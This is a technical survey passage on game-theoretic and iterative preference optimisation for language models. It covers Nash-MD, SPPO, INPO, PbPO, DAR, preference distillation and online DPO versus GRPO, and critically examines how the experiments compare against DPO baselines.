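Suppose a prompt has three answers, D, E and F. D beats E, E beats F, and F beats D, each in 70% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 70% win rate means a reward gap of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The reward would have to drop by 0.85 from D to E, from E to F, and from F back to D, which is impossible. If the labeller compares each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

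A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins $(0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 50\%$ of its comparisons with each of D, E and F, while a policy that always gives D loses 70% of its comparisons with F.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that a group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank the answers D, E, F from best to worst, a third rank them E, F, D, and a third rank them F, D, E. Then two thirds prefer D to E, two thirds prefer E to F, and two thirds prefer F to D.

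The fitted reward depends on which answers are more common in the training pairs. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives each answer a third of the time, but the current policy gives D half the time and E and F a quarter of the time each. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to many pairs from the current policy is highest for F, which beats D. At $\beta = 0.1$, the next policy gives F 87% of the time. If the next reward is fitted only to pairs from that policy, it is highest for E, which beats F, and the policy after that gives E more than 99% of the time.

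Munos and colleagues propose learning a *preference model*, which takes both answers as input and predicts which one wins. With unlimited data, it learns how often one answer in each pair beats the other, regardless of which policy generated the pairs, so developers can keep the model between rounds and train it further.

### The KL-penalised game

Let $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ be the chance that the labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$. The only restriction is that $P(y \succ y' \mid x) + P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 1$. Two players each choose a policy, and the payoff is

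$$J(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

The first player tries to raise the payoff $J$, and the second tries to lower it. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and by symmetry both players use the same policy, $\pi^*$, in it. Since $J(\pi^*,\pi^*) = \tfrac12$, the payoff of $\pi^*$ against any opponent is at least one half.

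Against a fixed opponent $\pi'$, the first player faces the usual KL-penalised problem, with the win rate $P(y\succ\pi')$ in place of the reward. The best reply is therefore $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi')/\beta}$, suitably normalised. At the equilibrium, the policy is the best reply to itself:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\,\succ\,\pi^*)/\beta}.$$

The table solves this equation for the circle when the reference policy favours D.

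| Policy | D | E | F | Highest win rate of any answer against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 80% | 10% | 10% | 64% |
| Equilibrium, $\beta = 0.1$ | 58% | 8% | 34% | 60% |
| Equilibrium, $\beta = 0.01$ | 34% | 30% | 37% | 51% |
| Equilibrium, no penalty | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, F still beats the equilibrium policy 60% of the time. This is consistent with the guarantee because always answering F incurs a penalty of $0.1\log 10 = 0.23$. The equilibrium is hard to beat in unpenalized win rate only when $\beta$ is small.

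Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium represents diverse preferences better than a reward does. In their example, the combined preferences of three nearly equal groups of people form a cycle. The policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives the same answer, but a tiny change in group sizes can switch which one. The equilibrium still gives each answer about a third of the time after such a change. But their comparison leaves out the KL penalty. With a penalty and a uniform reference policy, a tiny difference in reward would barely move the reward-based policy either.

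The game differs from reward maximisation even when the Bradley-Terry model holds, because its payoff is a win probability. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* notes that replacing $P$ with its log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, turns the payoff into a reward difference and separates the game into two ordinary KL-penalised problems.

### Choosing an informative opponent

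That paper, by Ye and colleagues, extends the two-policy design of GSHF to this game. The learner has $N$ candidate preference functions, one of which is true. Each round $t$ has four steps:

1. Fit a preference function $\hat P_t$ by maximum likelihood to all the labelled pairs so far.
2. Set the main policy $\pi_t$ to the equilibrium of the game under $\hat P_t$.
3. Choose the exploring policy $\tilde\pi_t$ whose win rate against $\pi_t$ is most uncertain.
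4. For each of $m$ prompts, draw one answer from each policy and have the pair labelled.

The uncertainty about an opponent $\pi'$ is

$$\Gamma_t(\pi') = \max_{P}\;\frac{\big|P(\pi_t\succ\pi') - \hat P_t(\pi_t\succ\pi')\big|}{\sqrt{\lambda + \frac1m\sum_{i}\big(P(y_i\succ y_i') - \hat P_t(y_i\succ y_i')\big)^2}},$$

where the maximum runs over the candidates, the sum over past pairs, and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. The value is large if some candidate agrees with $\hat P_t$ on the past pairs but predicts a very different result against $\pi'$.

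In the circle, suppose the labeller has compared D with E and E with F many times, but never F with D. A Bradley-Terry learner would infer that D beats F 84% of the time, leaving little reason to collect that comparison. A learner that allows cycles cannot infer this from the existing labels. If its main policy mostly gives D, the opponent with the most uncertain result against it is one that gives F, and the next labels compare the two and show that F usually wins.

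Ye and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, one of the main policies has a payoff of at least $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ against every opponent. This takes $T$ rounds, where $T$ is about twice the *eluder coefficient*, which has the same role here as the eluder dimension in the bound for KL-UCB. Each round needs

$$m = \frac{18\,T\log(2TN/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labels. With an eluder coefficient of 10, 100 candidates, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the total is about 8 million labels. The formula contains no explicit factor of $e^{R_{\max}}$ because the payoff is a probability, but in the Bradley-Terry case their bound on the uncertainty contains an exponential factor in the reward range.

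With a fixed dataset, their guarantee depends on how well the data cover comparisons between the equilibrium policy and every possible opponent. When a single reward explains the preferences, covering the answers of one good policy can be enough. They consider good coverage unlikely for language models, and report an average KL divergence of 456 between the answers of two chat models from the same family, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2B.

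Their practical version replaces the exploring policy with the best of four answers from the main policy. It approximates the equilibrium with *self-play IPO*, which draws both answers from the policy in training and minimises

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

Each label compares two answers, but the policy has only one log-ratio per answer. Minimizing the squared error therefore averages an answer's labels over all its opponents, which gives its win rate against the current policy. In the experiments, training with this loss did not converge properly until each log-probability was divided by the answer's length, a change that the theory does not cover.

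They ran three rounds of training from the same fine-tuned Mistral 7B as GSHF's larger experiment, using 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and an 8-billion-parameter preference model as the labeller. Scored by the same preference model, the result beat offline IPO 78% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, its win rate without length correction was 17.7%, compared with 9.3% for offline DPO and 9.4% for offline IPO. They did not include an iterative DPO baseline, so the gain may come from the repeated rounds rather than the game. GSHF, which trains with DPO, had reached 30.5% from the same starting model, though with a different labeller that favoured long answers.

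### Accuracy without a reward

Ye and colleagues also trained reward models and preference models on the same data, starting from the same language models. The figures are accuracies on RewardBench.

| Starting model | Type | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Reward model | 95.0% | 40.8% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 2B | Preference model | 96.0% | 40.5% | 82.8% | 80.7% |
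| Llama 3 8B | Reward model | 99.4% | 65.0% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Preference model | 98.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 94.8% |

As in *RLHF Workflow*, the preference models are better mainly at reasoning. This is a good reason to use one as a labeller, but it is weak evidence of cyclic preferences, because the reasoning questions cover mathematics and code, where correct answers should beat incorrect ones and cycles are least likely. The advantage more plausibly comes from giving the model both solutions together, which lets it detect where they differ.

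Ye and colleagues also cite the roughly 70% accuracy of reward models on human labels as a sign that human preferences are too complicated for the Bradley-Terry model. But even if labels followed that model exactly, the true reward would predict the winner only 73% of the time at a reward difference of 1.

### Nash-MD, SPPO and INPO

The equation for the equilibrium has $\pi^*$ on both sides, so it does not give the policy directly. Repeatedly replacing the current policy with the best reply to it can cycle, much as the fitted rewards do in the first example. Practical methods therefore move the policy only part of the way toward the best reply in each round.

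Munos and colleagues call their method Nash-MD, for mirror descent, the optimisation technique behind it. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, introduced SPPO, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, introduced INPO. With $\eta$ for the step size and

$$\pi_t^{\text{mix}} \propto \pi_t^{\,1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta\beta},$$

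the three updates look almost the same:

| Method | Opponent | Next policy, proportional to | Role of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | $\pi_t^{\text{mix}}$ | $\pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t^{\text{mix}})}$ | KL penalty, and part of the opponent |
| SPPO | $\pi_t$ | $\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}$ | Starting point only |
| INPO | $\pi_t$ | $\pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}$ | KL penalty |

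**Nash-MD** does not use a DPO-style loss. For each prompt, it draws $y$ from the current policy and $y'$ from a blend of the current and reference policies, then moves the model along

$$\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\Big(P(y\succ y') - \tfrac12 - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big).$$

In practice, the model samples from the blend token by token, as in PILAF.

**SPPO** fits the log-ratio of each answer separately, minimising

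$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t) - \tfrac12\big)\Big)^2.$$

SPPO makes an answer more likely if it wins more than half of its comparisons and less likely if it wins fewer. This counters DPO's tendency to make even preferred answers less likely. SPPO estimates $\hat P(y\succ\pi_t)$ by comparing several answers from $\pi_t$ with one another, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

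**INPO** avoids this estimate. It fits pairs from $\pi_t$ with the loss

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)} - \eta\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} - (1-\eta\beta)\log\frac{\pi_t(y^+)}{\pi_t(y^-)} - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2.$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that the minimiser of this loss is the update in the table. If $\eta = 1/\beta$, the terms with $\pi_t$ drop out and the loss becomes the one used in self-play IPO. A smaller $\eta$ keeps the next policy closer to the current one.

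The guarantees differ in which policy they cover. For Nash-MD with a decreasing step size, Munos and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 updates. INPO has a bound of the same form with a constant at least four times as large. SPPO guarantees that the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, but only for the average of all the policies so far, so a developer would have to store them all. In the circle, each exact SPPO update takes the policy further from the uniform equilibrium, although the average approaches it. Wu and colleagues nevertheless use the last policy in their experiments. All three results assume exact win rates.

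*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves that the last policy can also converge without a KL penalty if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per step. The circle meets this condition, but real prompts usually don't, because an answer that loses to all the others gets zero probability in an equilibrium without a penalty.

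SPPO and INPO sample all their answers from $\pi_t$, so like online DPO they can miss a good answer that the model rarely gives. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) studies exploration for such methods.

### Scores against iterative DPO

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of forum posts, with a large PaLM 2 model as the judge. They compared it with a conventional RLHF model but not with iterative DPO. With a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy in the blend, Nash-MD beat the RLHF model 60% of the time. A model trained against the current policy alone beat it 49% of the time. A model trained against the fixed starting model beat it 15% of the time, although it beat the starting model 94% of the time. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods and say that the experiment was not meant to show that one is superior.

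Wu and colleagues compared SPPO with iterative DPO. They started from Mistral 7B Instruct and ran three rounds on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In each round the model generated five answers per prompt, PairRM ranked them, and training used the best and worst. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
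| Iterative DPO | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% | 2,189 |
| Iterative IPO | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% | 2,163 |

(The paper's text gives IPO 25.45%, which does not match its own table.)

SPPO kept improving while the other two declined. In grade-school mathematics, SPPO scored 42.7%, close to the starting model's 41.9%, whereas iterative DPO fell to 32.3%.

However, the company Snorkel AI had already trained a model with three rounds of iterative DPO from the same starting point, with the same labeller and prompts. That model scored 26.39%, four points above Wu and colleagues' own DPO run and two below SPPO. The two DPO runs therefore differed more from each other than the better one did from SPPO. On MT-Bench, Snorkel's model scored 7.58 and SPPO scored 7.59.

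Zhang and colleagues compared all three methods using the starting model and general recipe of *RLHF Workflow*, with eight answers per prompt and three rounds. They used that project's Bradley-Terry reward model and its pairwise preference model as labellers.

| Method | Labeller | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% | 8.22 |
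| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% | 8.27 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% | 8.26 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% | 8.43 |

This is also a check on SPPO by a different group. SPPO beat iterative DPO by 4.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 but was slightly behind it on Arena-Hard. When training started from Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct instead, iterative DPO scored 35.4% on AlpacaEval 2, SPPO 39.2% and INPO 41.8%.

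### The game, the loss or the labeller

When the reward model labels the pairs, INPO scores 9.3 points higher than iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 10.5 points higher on Arena-Hard. A reward model places all answers on one scale, so its preferences contain no cycles. The ability to handle cycles therefore cannot explain this lead, which is most of INPO's advantage.

Tuning could explain part of it. Zhang and colleagues tried five step sizes for INPO and report no such search for the other methods. Converted to the notation used here, they chose $\eta = 200$ and $\beta \approx 0.0017$. With these values, INPO's loss sets a target of 100 for the difference between the log-ratios of the winner and the loser. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's weight on a pair is already below 1% once that difference reaches 50. The two methods may therefore have moved the model by different amounts. Small changes in the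 recipe, such as the length penalty in *RLHF Workflow*, also affect iterative DPO strongly.

Two methods can also solve the same game and get very different results. INPO without its KL penalty has the same theoretical update as SPPO, but it scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with the preference model, compared with 32.8% for SPPO. Adding the penalty raised INPO's score by only 1.0 point with the preference model, and by 2.2 points with the reward model.

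The evidence suggests that SPPO's advantage over iterative DPO comes from its loss. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) describes the SPPO paper's iterative DPO baseline as SPPO with a DPO-style loss and everything else unchanged. When Wu and colleagues estimated each answer's win rate from only the best and worst answers, SPPO reached 28.26%, compared with 28.53% when they used all five, so an accurate win rate against the current policy seems to matter little. *S-SPPO* (2026) criticises the margins in SPPO's loss as uncalibrated and adjusts them based on how similar the two answers are in meaning.

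Iterative DPO is close to a method for solving the game. If the labeller's preferences are nearly even, fitting DPO to many pairs from $\pi_t$ gives each answer an implicit reward of about $4\big(P(y\succ\pi_t) - \tfrac12\big)$, up to a constant. When the reference policy resets each round, this is SPPO's update with $\eta = 4/\beta$, or 40 at $\beta = 0.1$. Wu and colleagues used $\eta = 1{,}000$. They also point out that the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, another method designed for the game, uses the ordinary DPO loss.

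The effect of the labeller is less consistent. On AlpacaEval 2, replacing the reward model with the preference model added 0.2 points to iterative DPO's score and 5.0 to INPO's, as one would expect if INPO made better use of preferences that no reward can represent. On Arena-Hard, however, iterative DPO gained more than INPO (5.4 points versus 3.1).

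## How later methods use iterative DPO and its variants as baselines

Papers that introduce a new alignment method often report that it beats iterative or online DPO. The gain may come from the new idea, but it could also come from a better labeller, more answers per prompt or more careful tuning. INPO's lead over iterative DPO could have any of these causes. Three papers from 2026 claim that their methods match or beat iterative DPO. One uses an exploring policy, another measures the KL penalty partly from the current policy, and the third generates no new answers. Other experiments compare iterative DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each of several answers to a prompt against their average.

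### PbPO: an exploring policy with a cautious update

Preference-based policy optimisation (PbPO), which Jia (2026) introduced in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, takes its sampling rule largely from GSHF. In each round it pairs an answer from the previous policy, $\pi_{t-1}$, with one from an exploring policy that maximises uncertainty. Unlike GSHF, it sets no limit on how far the exploring policy may move. The learner then collects every reward function that explains the labels almost as well as the best fit does. Call this set $\mathcal{R}_t$. The next policy is the one with the largest improvement under the least favourable reward in the set:

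$$\pi_t = \arg\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_t}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{t-1}}[r(y)]\Big).$$

Jia calls this step "reward-aware exploration", but taking the minimum makes it pessimistic. An answer whose reward is poorly known is scored low, so exploration comes only from the sampling rule. The objective has no KL penalty. In practice, PbPO trains the policy and the reward model against each other with alternating gradient steps. Its regret bound grows like $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$ for $d$ features, where $\kappa$ is exponential in the reward range, as in GSHF's bound.

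Jia started from fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B and ran 300 rounds of 32 pairs each, 9,600 in total. GPT-4 labelled PbPO's pairs. The online DPO baseline also ran 300 rounds, on pairs that the policy generated itself, in the style of Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 method in which the model judges its own answers. Jia does not state whether the baseline used GPT-4's labels or the model's own, and does not report the baseline's $\beta$, learning rate or number of answers per prompt.

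The scores are average accuracies on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, over three seeds.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4% | 63.6% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 65.9% |
| Online DPO, 300 rounds | 50.8% | 67.2% |
| PbPO, 100 rounds | 52.7% | 69.0% |
| PbPO, 300 rounds | 57.1% | 71.8% |
| PbPO, 300 rounds, reward for each token | 57.6% | 72.4% |

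These benchmarks have correct answers, so the results don't depend on a judge's preferences. PbPO also outperformed online DPO with a third as many rounds, which would be good evidence that it needs fewer labels if both methods used the same labeller and batch size.

PbPO's gains are surprisingly large. It raised Llama 2's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 48.3% to 57.1%, whereas three rounds of iterative DPO in *RLHF Workflow* hardly changed such scores compared with offline DPO. Jia drew the prompts from "the training set" without naming it. If the prompts resembled the benchmark questions, the model could have learned from GPT-4's labels which answers were correct, and a baseline that judged its own answers would not have had this advantage.

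Jia's ablation on Llama 2 is more informative about the method itself because it changes one part at a time. Replacing the exploring policy with the previous policy, so that both answers came from the same model, lowered the final accuracy. Replacing the pessimistic update with ordinary reward fitting followed by policy optimisation lowered it more. The pessimistic update therefore seems to matter more than the exploration.

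### DAR: a penalty from two models

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, start from a conflict in PPO. Its KL penalty holds the model near the starting point, while a separate mechanism, clipping, keeps each update near the current policy. Late in training these two are far apart, and a good policy may not be close to both. Their method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), replaces both restrictions with a single weighted penalty:

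$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(y)] - \beta\Big(\omega\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + (1-\omega)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big).$$

The advantage $A(y)$ is the score of answer $y$ minus the average score of the answers to that prompt, and $\omega$ is the share of the penalty measured from the reference policy. The best next policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\omega}\,\pi_t^{\,1-\omega}\,e^{A/\beta}$. DAR approximates it by fine-tuning the model on its own answers, weighting each by $(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_t)^{\omega}\,e^{A/\beta}$, capped at 20.

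Repeating this update changes the strength of the penalty. If every update is exact and the reward stays the same, the log-ratio $\ell_t = \log(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ follows, up to a constant,

$$\ell_{t+1} = (1-\omega)\,\ell_t + \frac{r}{\beta}, \qquad\text{which converges to}\qquad \frac{r}{\omega\beta}.$$

The final policy is the optimum of the ordinary objective $J$ with the coefficient $\omega\beta$. In the example with answers A and B, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\omega = 0.1$ give a coefficient of 0.05, and the final policy almost always gives B instead of 45% of the time. Setting $\omega = 0$ is the same as resetting the reference policy after every update. In He and colleagues' tests, this setting produced unnecessarily long answers, 8% of which never reached an end marker.

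The main DAR experiment uses $\omega = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, with advantages scaled to a standard deviation of 1. While the policy is still near the reference, an answer that scores 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the maximum weight of 20, and one that scores 0.15 below average gets a weight of 0.05. At these settings, DAR comes close to ordinary fine-tuning on the better answers.

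In the experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen2 7B separately for summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness. Qwen2-72B-Instruct labelled the answers, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's on 1,000 test prompts. They copied the online DPO settings from Guo and colleagues' 2024 framework, including $\beta = 0.1$ and five passes through the prompts. DAR made one pass for summarisation and two for the other tasks, with four answers per prompt. The figures are win rates for each method's best checkpoint, averaged over three seeds.

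| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 75.5% |
| Online DPO | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |

Three quarters of DAR's lead over online DPO comes from the summaries. Extra sampling cannot explain the lead, because online DPO samples ten answers per prompt (two in each of five passes) and DAR samples four.

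The labels did differ, because online DPO learned from comparisons while DAR and GRPO learned from scores between 1 and 10. When He and colleagues turned such scores into preferences, the preferences matched people's on 75% of summary pairs, 73% of helpfulness pairs and 74% of harmlessness pairs. When the labeller compared two answers directly, the match was 71%, 71% and 67%. Building DPO's pairs from the same scores would have removed this difference. The difference probably accounts for only a small part of the result, because DAR's lead is smallest on harmlessness, where the scores helped most, and GRPO used the same scores and still lost by 15 points on summaries.

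Tuning is a more serious problem for the comparison with DPO. He and colleagues list four values of $\beta$ and five of $\omega$ for DAR, six values of $\beta$ for GRPO, and only the copied setting for DPO. A weaker penalty alone does not explain DAR's lead over GRPO, because GRPO's range went down to 0.001, but it could still explain the lead over DPO.

A second experiment used Qwen2.5 7B, a different labeller and GPT-5.1 as the judge. DAR averaged 82.6% and GRPO 75.2%, which supports DAR's advantage over reinforcement learning methods, but the experiment did not include DPO.

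He and colleagues also claim a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence, but they measure DAR's divergence from the blend of the two models and the other methods' divergence from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When the policy equals $\pi_t$, its divergence from the blend is at most $\omega$ times its divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so at most one tenth of it when $\omega = 0.1$. The curves therefore cannot show that DAR stays closer to the reference policy than the other methods do at a given reward.

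### Preference distillation: a reward model without new answers

Iterative DPO often beats offline DPO even when its reward model was trained on the same labels, which is odd because a reward model cannot add information missing from the labels. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that an explicit reward model extracts more from limited data than DPO's implicit reward does.

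Their method, Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), first fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the dataset. Let $\hat p$ be its predicted chance that the recorded winner beats the loser, and let $u$ be the weight given to the recorded label. The method then trains the policy on the original pairs with the target $q = u + (1-u)\hat p$ in place of a certain win:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[q\log\sigma(\Delta\hat r) + (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta\hat r)\Big], \qquad \Delta\hat r = \hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-).$$

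When $u = 1$, this is ordinary DPO, which is weak on small samples. When $u = 0$ and $\hat p = 0.73$, training stops at an implicit reward gap of 1, which is the true gap in the example with A and B.

To test whether DPO overfits, Zhang and colleagues assigned the winner of each training pair at random. DPO on Pythia 1.4B memorised these labels almost perfectly, and its loss on correctly labelled test pairs rose. A reward model built on the same network stayed at chance level on both the training and test pairs.

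In the main test, a reward model based on Mistral 7B supplied the labels and evaluated the results. All methods started from the same fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B and used 4,700 prompts, with $\beta = 0.05$ and the same learning rate and batch size. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each on a third of the prompts. The policy generated eight answers per prompt, and a reward model trained on the original labels picked the best and worst.

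| Method | Wins against starting model | Wins against preferred answers in the data | Average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 63.3% | 0.92 |
| Preference distillation | 82.7% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.0% | 29.5% | 41.2% | |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78.0% | 45.7% | 61.8% | |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 2.67 |

Distillation closes only half the gap between offline and iterative DPO, though Zhang and colleagues call the final results comparable. Iterative DPO was also still improving when training stopped.

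The efficiency claim is stronger. Fitting and applying the reward model takes about 0.63 hours, the difference between the first two rows. If the three rounds of iterative DPO are equally long, each takes about 0.68 hours. After 1.55 hours, iterative DPO would still be in its second round, with an average below 62%, while distillation would have reached 68%.

Another experiment separates the effect of the reward model from that of the new answers. When the policy's implicit reward labelled the new answers, three rounds of iterative DPO averaged 66.8%, 3.5 points above offline DPO. Using the explicit reward model instead added a further 5.9 points. Distilling that model's probabilities, rather than training on its binary labels, raised the average to 74.3%, so distillation works better when combined with iterative DPO than when it replaces it.

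Noisy labels reverse the ranking of distillation and iterative DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, distillation averaged 59.6% and iterative DPO 54.4%. With 45% flipped, distillation fell to 39.9%, while iterative DPO dropped from 19.3% after its first round to 11.3% after its third. Repeated rounds amplify a bad reward model's mistakes because each round trains on the pairs that the model rates as most different.

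### Online DPO against GRPO

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared DPO with GRPO, which became popular through its use in training reasoning models. They varied how often the model that generates answers receives the latest weights. Online DPO updates this model after every training step, and offline DPO never updates it. The settings in between, which they call *semi-online*, are close to iterative DPO but usually generate new answers more often.

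All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer, and DPO trained on one correct and one incorrect answer chosen at random. If the answers to a prompt were all correct or all wrong, neither method learned from it. The figures are accuracies on two problem sets, with standard errors over 50 sampled solutions per problem.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath |
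|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% ± 1.6 | 33.9% ± 0.6 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% ± 1.6 | 36.4% ± 0.6 |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9% ± 1.2 | 39.3% ± 0.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 39.4% ± 0.5 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% ± 1.2 | 39.6% ± 0.5 |
| GRPO | 58.1% ± 1.3 | 38.8% ± 0.5 |

The last four rows are practically tied. The algebra suggests why. Suppose a share $p$ of the $N$ answers to a prompt is correct, so the advantage is $1-p$ for a correct answer and $-p$ for a wrong one. Leaving out its KL term, GRPO moves the model along

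$$\sum_{i=1}^N A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i) = N\,p(1-p)\,\big(\bar g_{\text{correct}} - \bar g_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over the correct or the wrong answers. At the start of training, DPO with a random correct and a random wrong answer moves the model along the same difference on average. The two methods weight prompts differently. GRPO gives a prompt that the model solves half the time nearly three times the weight of one it solves 10% of the time, while DPO gives both the same weight. GRPO also averages over all the answers, which makes its updates less noisy.

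For open-ended requests, Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 real user prompts and the 8-billion-parameter reward model Athene. DPO trained on the best and worst answers, and GRPO used all the scores. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 21.3% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
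| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.3% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7% | 60.7% | 58.5% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 55.0% | 59.1% | 54.3% |

Online DPO leads in three columns and GRPO in the last, and both are far ahead of offline DPO in all four. He and colleagues tuned only GRPO, but their results were also mixed. GRPO beat online DPO by 4.6 points on summaries and 2.0 on harmlessness, but trailed by 1.9 on helpfulness. Neither set of tests shows that one of the two methods is generally better for open-ended tasks.

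Semi-online DPO performs about as well as online DPO, so developers can refresh the answers every 10 or 100 steps and generate many of them in parallel. In the mathematics test, this did not measurably reduce accuracy.

### What the comparisons hold equal

Each of these experiments controls some differences and leaves others open.

| | PbPO and online DPO | DAR and online DPO | Distillation and iterative DPO | Online DPO and GRPO |
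|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Prompts | 300 rounds each | Same prompts, but 1–2 passes for DAR and 5 for DPO | Same 4,700, each used once | Same for each task |
| Labels | GPT-4 for PbPO, source unclear for DPO | Same labeller, scores for DAR and comparisons for DPO | Same original labels; iterative DPO adds labels from a reward model | Same checker or reward model |
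| Answers per prompt | 2 for PbPO, not stated for DPO | 4 for DAR, 2 per pass for DPO | No new ones for distillation, 8 for iterative DPO | A group for both; DPO trains on one pair from it |
| Updates | Not stated | 4 per batch, with more passes for DPO | About 73 each | Up to 1,500 steps on chat, then the best checkpoint |
| Reference model | No KL penalty for PbPO, not stated for DPO | Starting and current models for DAR, starting model for DPO | Starting model for both | Fixed or regularly updated for DPO, depending on the run |
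| Tuning | Five values of one setting for PbPO, none reported for DPO | Four values of $\beta$ and five of $\omega$ for DAR, copied settings for DPO | Shared settings, plus several values of $u$ | Separate settings for each task |
| Seeds | Three | Three | No spread reported | Errors cover sampled answers or test questions, not repeated training |

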